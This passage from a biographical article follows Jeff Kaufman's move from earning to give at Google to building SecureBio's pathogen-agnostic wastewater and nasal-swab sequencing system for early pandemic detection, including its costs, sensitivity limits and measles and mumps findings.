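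He thought the need to build the field was a stronger reason to start early. If the problem became urgent, it would help to have trained researchers and a respectable academic path already in place. He also worried that machine-learning researchers would come to see safety as a subject for cranks. In *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (Kaufman, 2017), he cited Open Philanthropy's notes on cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, two fields whose supporters promoted them heavily before they had scientific results. Scientists in neighbouring fields became hostile, and the new fields struggled to attract people who could do the technical work.

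Kaufman published his conclusion in September 2017, in the last post of the *Superintelligence Risk Project* (Kaufman, 2017). He was not convinced either that AI risk should be a high priority or that it shouldn't. He thought human-level AI was still "pretty far" away, in both time and technical work, and favoured slow, steady growth of the field by the people best suited to it. By 2026, when he wrote *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, he thought transformative AI was coming very quickly.

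Conversations like these are good for finding out why people disagree. Kaufman had guessed that researchers differed over whether safety work was useful mainly because they differed over how far off human-level AI was, and through the conversations he came to think this was wrong. They can't show how common each view is, because he found people through his own contacts and some of them kept their views private. The large surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group, has run since 2016 are better for that. Neither method can settle who is right. Kaufman thought the core questions could be answered better, but only by someone who knew much more about machine learning than he did.

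He also learned from the project that he didn't enjoy this kind of work full time, particularly alone. He had applied for a grant to continue but withdrew after the phone interview. On 17 August he announced his return in *Rejoining Google* (Kaufman, 2017) and restored his target of giving half. The couple donated $142,000 that year, compared with $160,635 in 2016, so the attempt at direct work had reduced their donations only a little.

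### The decision of 2022

Kaufman returned to Google believing that earning to give was probably not where he could do the most good. His view had changed around 2016, but he hadn't found direct work that suited him. In his resignation post, Kaufman gave three reasons for leaving in 2022:

- Effective altruism had much more money, which made donations less important than work that money couldn't easily buy.
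- Some efforts to prevent human extinction and other global catastrophes, particularly biological ones, now had good feedback loops, meaning that people could tell whether they were making progress. The lack of these had long been his main doubt about such work.
- He had found a job in Boston, working in person, where he could use his skills on one of these problems.

The last reason meets the constraints he had set in 2017, and the other two might not have persuaded him without a job of this kind. The feedback he had in mind is limited, though, because engineers can check whether a detection system finds viruses already circulating, but nobody can directly observe how well it would catch an engineered pandemic unless one occurs.

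The decision took ten weeks. Over the weekend of 26 March, a conversation with friends got Kaufman thinking about direct work again. One of them, who worked at 80,000 Hours, emailed him on 28 March to suggest biosecurity, where several projects now needed engineers. On 4 April he wrote to Will Bradshaw, and they met on the 29th. On 8 April he wrote to Chris Bakerlee at Open Philanthropy, who suggested people to talk to. He consulted others during two weeks in Britain that month.

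In May he read about biosecurity and talked to three groups he was strongly considering. They were the NAO; Alvea, a start-up developing vaccines; and SecureDNA, which screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. At dinner with housemates on 23 May, he realised that with three strong options he was very unlikely to stay at Google, and he gave notice the next day. He chose the NAO on 4 June and started there on 13 June.

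Kaufman later explained the choice in comments on *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity* (Kaufman, 2023). He chose biology over AI because it offered better prospects for working in person in Boston, some of the work was just as computational, and he thought effective altruists were putting too much into AI relative to biology. He thought the NAO had good people and was working on an important problem, but was too academic and had too little experience building things and moving quickly.

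### After FTX

Five months after Kaufman changed jobs, the first of his reasons became much weaker. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had been a major new source of money for effective altruism. Fortune (2022) reported that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, often told journalists he had gone into finance because of earning to give. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 (Williams, *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding*). The staff of its main grant-making fund had already resigned because they could no longer process grants, as Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*.

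In *Still donating half*, Wise (2024) recalled that she and Kaufman had planned to donate a smaller share of their income once he took the pay cut, perhaps 30 or even 10 percent. In *Our 2022 Giving*, Kaufman (2022) wrote that the collapse had made donations more valuable, and that they would give half of their income for the whole year. He still expected to give a smaller share in 2023, but they kept giving half.

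In October 2023, after the collapse, he wrote that earning to give had become more valuable and projects harder to keep funded, but he still thought his work was worth enough more than his donations to justify the move. He warned that this wouldn't be true for everyone. He advised people in his old position to apply for a job doing direct work and ask the organisation whether it would rather have their time or their money.

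That test is useful, but the sum involved is larger than the donation. An organisation that took Kaufman's donation instead of hiring him would also save his salary, and could use both to hire someone else. To justify the move, he had to contribute more to the project than whatever it could have bought with that money.

### What the move cost in donations

The couple donated $264,727 in 2020 and $400,000 in 2021, but only $74,000 in 2023, Kaufman's first full calendar year at the NAO. This suggests the move reduced their donations by about $190,000 to $326,000 a year. At Wave, he had expected to give up about $100,000 a year.

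This estimate assumes that Kaufman's pay at Google would have stayed at its 2020 or 2021 level and that the couple would have kept giving about half. His pay could easily have fallen, and with 2019 as the baseline, when they gave $235,026, the cost would be about $161,000. The figures also cover joint income, and Wise was taking less than her employer offered, so his move may not account for the whole drop. Kaufman warned in *Accounting for Foregone Pay* that estimates of what people give up can easily be "way off".

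In October 2023 Kaufman said there was "a sense in which" his impact so far had been zero, because the NAO had no system that could flag a pandemic. He still thought the expected value of the work was much higher than that of his donations. By 2026 he considered the move to direct work well worth the lower donations, because many projects mainly lacked dedicated people to get them started. He hasn't published a calculation for this judgement like the one he made for Wave.

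### An engineer without biology training

Kaufman's last formal biology class was in ninth grade. At Google he had led a team and read several hundred emails a day using foot controls. A year into the new job he managed nobody, had whole days without meetings and spent most of his time writing code and analysing data. He also helped other researchers with software, which was close to the supporting role that had put him off biotech in 2017.

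He found that much of his experience carried over, including programming, technical writing, experimental design and project planning, though he wished he had been better at data analysis. He learned the biology on the job, as he had learned web performance and advertising. He thinks this works only if enough of the team has real training in the field. A senior engineer can then be very useful alongside experts who are busy or lack the engineer's skills.

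He was less encouraging to a new computer science graduate who asked about making the same move. He replied that his long experience had made up for what he didn't know about biology, and that the field had few senior people looking for juniors to train. His years of public writing had also helped, because people in biosecurity already had a sense of what to expect from him.

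## Building a pandemic early-warning system at SecureBio

Kaufman learned about pandemic early-warning systems from an EA Forum post in which Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Ethan Alley listed projects that could reduce catastrophic biological risk, with an early detection centre at the top. In *Transcript*, the text of a talk on how the project grew, Kaufman (2026) recalled thinking that it would be good for some people to work on it. Alley was then running Alvea, one of the groups Kaufman considered joining in 2022. Snyder-Beattie leads biosecurity grant-making at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which now provides most of the money for SecureBio's detection work.

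Kaufman warned his audience that the story would sound neater than it was, because mistakes, personality conflicts and luck had shaped key decisions. SecureBio's published history gives dates and changes of organisation but leaves out the conflicts.

### The problem and the 2021 proposal

People have discovered past pandemics by noticing sick patients, especially unusual clusters of them. In *Jeff Kaufman*, Kaufman gives HIV as an example of an infection that this method catches late, because people carry it long before they have symptoms. He calls this kind of outbreak a stealth pandemic. Something like a "super Ebola" would also be terrible, but everyone would know about it and could start responding at once.

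The Nucleic Acid Observatory began in 2021 in Sculpting Evolution, Kevin Esvelt's research group at MIT. Esvelt, Michael McLaren and Adam Marblestone prepared its founding paper, *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (Nucleic Acid Observatory Consortium, 2021). They started from the fact that every known organism has a genome made of DNA or RNA, and that fragments of this material wash into sewers and rivers. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory doesn't have to choose which organism to look for.

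The consortium's best example of early warning used a much older method. In 2013 Israel's polio monitoring programme found the virus in sewage from the town of Rahat. Health officials began mass vaccination and eliminated the virus before any child was paralysed. The programme found the virus because it was already looking for polio, but the consortium wanted the same warning for a virus nobody had seen before.

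Its proposed method looks for genetic sequences that are becoming more common. Software would cut the sequences from each sample into short overlapping pieces, about 30 to 40 letters long, and count how often each piece occurred. Most counts would stay fairly stable from week to week, but if a new virus was spreading, the counts for all the pieces of its genome would rise together. If one group of pieces appeared 5 times in one week, then 10, 20 and 40 times in the following weeks, the software would flag the group and join the overlapping pieces into a longer sequence, which scientists could then try to identify.

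The planned pilot would have tested wastewater from all 328 official ports of entry to the United States and water from 378 river basins. It would have cost about $760 million to set up and $700 million a year to run. A full system would have cost an estimated $3 billion to $10 billion a year. The plan's other goals were to find invasive species, count wild animals and record much of the genetic diversity on Earth. SecureBio's current work is far smaller and focuses on threats to people.

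### From MIT to SecureBio Detection

The project became a collaboration between Esvelt's group and SecureBio, then moved into SecureBio in stages and was fully part of it by early 2025. Kaufman announced the new name, SecureBio Detection, on 9 March 2026. SecureBio said it made the change because many calls with new contacts included a question about how the project and SecureBio were related. SecureBio also has a team that works on AI, and the new name presents the two as parallel teams. Kaufman wrote that retiring the old name made him sad.

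Kaufman joined as an engineer and later became co-lead, then Director of Detection. In *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens*, a talk he gave while co-leading the project, he said the methods he described were "all the work of a team". The SecureBio blog shows who did some of that work. Will Bradshaw and Simon Grimm compared ways of sampling a population, and Lennart Justen worked with them on sampling indoor air. Justen, Harmon Bhasin and McLaren studied the blood supply as another place to look for pathogens. Dan Rice worked with Kaufman on simulations of pandemic detection, and Evan Fields wrote about the team's method for reconstructing genomes.

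Much of the sampling and sequencing happens outside SecureBio. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes CASPER, the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs. Marc Johnson's laboratory at the University of Missouri sequences many of the samples and developed one of the two main laboratory methods. Dave O'Connor's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin-Madison runs public dashboards with Johnson's. Other members include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the laboratories of Rachel Poretsky in Chicago, Jason Rothman in Riverside and John Dennehy in New York.

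### From a sample to an alert

CASPER's partners collect wastewater every week. A laboratory extracts the genetic material with methods designed to favour viruses in general, then sequences it, typically producing about a billion read pairs. A read pair is two short sequences from the ends of one fragment. Most of the sequences have nothing to do with human disease.

Software then compares the reads in the file with known pathogens and raises an automatic alert if it finds one of concern. It also looks for chimeras, reads that join sequences from different sources, because these can be a sign of genetic engineering. SecureBio lists both searches as current uses of the data, but it lists the search for unexplained growth, the central idea in 2021, among its research areas.

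A single flagged read is too short for a scientist to learn much from it, so the team uses a program called Outward Assembly to find overlapping reads and rebuild the genome around it. The scientist can then see whether the sequence belongs to a virus, a harmless laboratory product or something else. In July 2025 the team reported that the program had done very well on a flagged read in which part of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was joined to a plasmid. Plasmids are small rings of DNA common in laboratory work.

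People used to review every read that the software flagged, but as the volume of sequencing grew, even that small fraction threatened to overwhelm them. In its March 2026 update, SecureBio reported that AI models now do the first review. The models receive the flagged reads, notes from the software and a set of criteria, and they can search a database of known sequences. They handle the clear-cut cases, which has reduced the work for human reviewers by about 80 percent. If a finding holds up, the team or one of its partners can notify the local health department.

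Most wastewater monitoring uses PCR instead of sequencing. A PCR test copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure, so its designers must first know what they want to find. It is sensitive and precise, and SecureBio considers it unmatched for quickly scaling up the search for one target. Sequencing costs more per target but covers many at once, and it can show which strain is present. The two methods work well together because sequencing could find a new threat, and laboratories could then design a PCR test for it and use it widely.

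### How much sequencing is enough

A virus can be present in a city's sewage and still be missing from the sequencing data, because it makes up such a tiny share of the genetic material. Suppose, for illustration, that a virus accounts for one read in ten million when it infects 1 percent of people in a week. A billion reads would then contain about 100 from the virus. If it infected 0.01 percent of people in a week, a billion reads would contain about one on average, and there would be a 37 percent chance of seeing none.

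To expect 100 reads at the lower rate, the laboratory would need 100 billion reads in total. The founding paper assumed a discounted price of $1,500 for a run of two billion, so sequencing one sample would cost $75,000 instead of $750. Catching an outbreak earlier therefore quickly becomes expensive, unless the laboratory can find samples or methods in which viruses make up a larger share of the material sequenced.

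A virus's real share of the sequencing reads has to be estimated from data, which Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues tried to do in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for virus detection and monitoring*, published in The Lancet Microbe in October 2025. Grimm and Kaufman contributed equally, and their co-authors were Rice, Bradshaw, McLaren and Charles Whittaker of Imperial College London. The team combined published wastewater sequencing data with estimates of how many people had been infected to relate a virus's share of the reads to its spread in the population.

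They identified ten suitable sequencing studies and used four in this part of the analysis. One, from Denmark, sequenced DNA and had 4 billion read pairs. The other three, from the United States, sequenced RNA and had 3 billion in total. Many important respiratory viruses, including influenza and SARS-CoV-2, have RNA genomes, so for these the analysis could use only the 3 billion RNA read pairs, about as many as three typical CASPER samples now provide. The laboratories had also used different methods, so a virus's share of the reads in one study may be a poor guide to its share in another. McLaren had earlier studied how the choice of method distorts metagenomic measurements.

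The team later found that wastewater sequencing was highly sensitive to SARS-CoV-2 but less sensitive to cold viruses, so a single sensitivity figure for the method would be misleading.

### Adding nasal swabs

Nasal swabs are one way to get better samples. Everyone who uses a toilet contributes to wastewater, but their viruses are mixed with a huge amount of other material. A swab contains much less of that material. Field samplers in a programme called Zephyr collect swabs from people around Boston. The laboratory pools many swabs before sequencing them, which is cheaper than testing each person separately.

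The team was collecting 300 to 800 swabs a week by November 2025 and had collected more than 16,000 by March 2026. Three-quarters of these came from that winter's respiratory season. The swabs contained four kinds of coronavirus other than SARS-CoV-2 and more than a dozen types of rhinovirus, a common cause of colds. The team often recovered nearly complete genomes, and it saw the same local variant of the coronavirus 229E in six sequencing runs.

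With swabs, the limit is the number of people who give one. If 1 percent of a typical group is infected in a week, that week's 300 to 800 swabs would include about three to eight infected people. At 0.01 percent, the programme would expect to swab one infected person every three to eight months. Deeper sequencing can't help if nobody in the pool has the virus, so finding an outbreak earlier through swabs means recruiting many more people, whereas with wastewater it mostly means paying for more sequencing.

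Aeroplane wastewater may combine some advantages of both. Working with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the company Ginkgo, the team found that human viruses made up a much larger fraction of the reads from aeroplane lavatories than from city sewage. SecureBio called the result preliminary and was seeking more samples.

In *Senior Research Scientist, Modeling & System Design* (2026), a job advertisement from November, SecureBio sought someone to work out whether swabs or wastewater are better for early detection, which sites to choose and how deeply to sequence each sample. These basic questions remain open after years of data collection, though the data should make them easier to answer.

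### Growth since 2025

A $3.03 million sequencing grant in April 2025 helped the project expand, though it was less than half a percent of the annual budget the founders had wanted for their pilot. According to the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), its two sequencing laboratories produced 487 billion read pairs between April and June, about twice the previous quarter's total. By November, the network covered 31 sites in 19 cities.

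*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes a CASPER release of data from 1,206 samples collected at 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. By March 2026, CASPER had supplied most of the metagenomic wastewater data in the Sequence Read Archive, a public database.

In June 2026, Kaufman wrote in *SecureBio Detection is Hiring Software Engineers* that the team was processing more than 50 billion read pairs a week from wastewater and swabs. That weekly volume was about equal to the combined total of all ten studies surveyed in the sensitivity paper, and at least a third higher than the weekly average a year earlier. He expected it to more than double within a year.

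He also wanted to cut the processing time from about 12 hours to 2. This part of the project is the closest to his old work at Google, since the task can be split among many computers. Saving ten hours would be useful, but it is only about 6 percent of the seven days that the fastest result by March 2026 took, from collecting a sample to notifying a health department. SecureBio thought it could reach five days, and eventually three with heavy investment. It planned to automate parts of the laboratory work to save staff time and shorten the process.

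Kaufman also co-authored a 2025 paper on METAGENE-1, an AI model with 7 billion parameters that learned patterns in DNA and RNA from wastewater much as a language model learns patterns in text. He and his co-authors hoped it would help with pandemic monitoring. SecureBio's published descriptions of how it produces alerts don't mention the model.

### What the system has found

CASPER's clearest successes involve measles. Its first detection of the wild virus matched a single known case in an area whose sewers serve more than a million people. Poretsky wrote a case study of that detection. By March 2026 the network had found measles 21 times, including the seven-day result, when Johnson notified a local health partner on 16 March about a sample from 9 March.

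Detecting one measles case among a million people is impressive, but it doesn't show that the system would usually detect a single case. The successful detections don't show how often the system missed measles that was present in the areas it monitored, and SecureBio acknowledged that it would also need to know this.

A mumps finding in November 2025, from a site downstream of an international airport, shows the value of reading the sequence. The virus didn't match the strains in circulation or the vaccine used in the United States, but it exactly matched a vaccine strain used in other countries. The team concluded that someone had probably been vaccinated shortly before flying in. A test that detected mumps without identifying the strain could have caused needless alarm. CASPER later found wild mumps too.

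The search for engineered sequences has also flagged a modified cytomegalovirus, which turned out to be harmless and to come from vaccine development at one of the sites. Nobody had programmed the software to look for that particular virus, so this is better evidence for the method than another measles detection would be. Kaufman had also tested the method by adding known engineered material to samples. The founders had proposed a similar but larger test, in which independent inspectors would secretly release harmless genetic material to see whether the people running the system noticed.

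Although none of these findings was a new pandemic, they show that the system can detect familiar viruses and at least some unfamiliar constructs, and that its staff can trace them to a plausible source.

### Other programmes

Other groups now do this work too. During the 2026 football World Cup, the company Biobot and two laboratories at Baylor College of Medicine monitored 14 sites that served about 14 million people. *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering* (Matus and Harrison, 2026), Biobot's own account, reports 983 viral species in 579 samples, 133 of them relevant to human health. The monitoring detected measles in places with and without reported cases, and found no sign of Ebola. The method first enriched the samples for a panel of more than 3,000 viruses, which made it much broader than PCR but less open-ended than CASPER's sequencing.

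Biobot also detected rubella at one site, where it stayed at a steady level and its sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. The company found a facility in the area that made rubella products but had no validated wastewater PCR test to confirm the source. Health departments asked how much confidence to place in a weak signal and what to tell the public. Matus and Harrison concluded that the response now needed more investment than the sequencing technology did. This applies to SecureBio too, since a warning in seven days helps little if officials take weeks to decide whether to believe it.

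*Multimodal genomic surveillance for respiratory pathogens at four U.S. international airports* (O'Connor, 2026) reported on air sampling by the CDC, Ginkgo and the University of Wisconsin-Madison. PCR found SARS-CoV-2 in 98.3 percent of the air samples and influenza A in 17.2 percent. The influenza results rose and fell with national clinical figures. The SARS-CoV-2 results did not correlate significantly with other measures, and detecting a virus in nearly every sample doesn't show whether it is becoming more common.

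Britain is expanding its wastewater monitoring beyond polio with £3 million from a government security fund. UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026) describes a programme called PRISM that will test for a wide range of pathogens. Kaufman thinks detection should be international and would count it as a success if someone else removed the threat.

### AI and engineered pandemics

Kaufman argues that AI has made this work more urgent. In his June 2026 hiring post, he wrote that AI systems are becoming better substitutes for expert biologists, which raises the risk that someone could engineer a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone detects it. The founders had also worried about engineered threats, but in 2021 they thought people still largely lacked the ability to make organisms that could spread in the wild.

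SecureBio's AI team has published evidence for part of his argument. In April 2025 Jasper Götting reported that AI models could give expert-level help with virology. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, so this result doesn't measure how much the overall risk has grown, and Kaufman's post doesn't quantify it. His concern predates these models, since by 2017 he thought that people were very vulnerable to airborne infections and that biological engineering was getting easier.

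Kaufman also considers the risk of a human attacker when deciding which kinds of research to support. Some scientists collect animal viruses and try to predict which could cause a pandemic. He thinks this makes people less safe because someone with bad intentions could use the results. Pathogen-agnostic detection doesn't require a list of dangerous viruses in advance. He hopes it could eventually deter attacks as well, since people have less reason to try an attack they expect to be detected and stopped. That would require a system that potential attackers believe works, and governments ready to act on its warnings.
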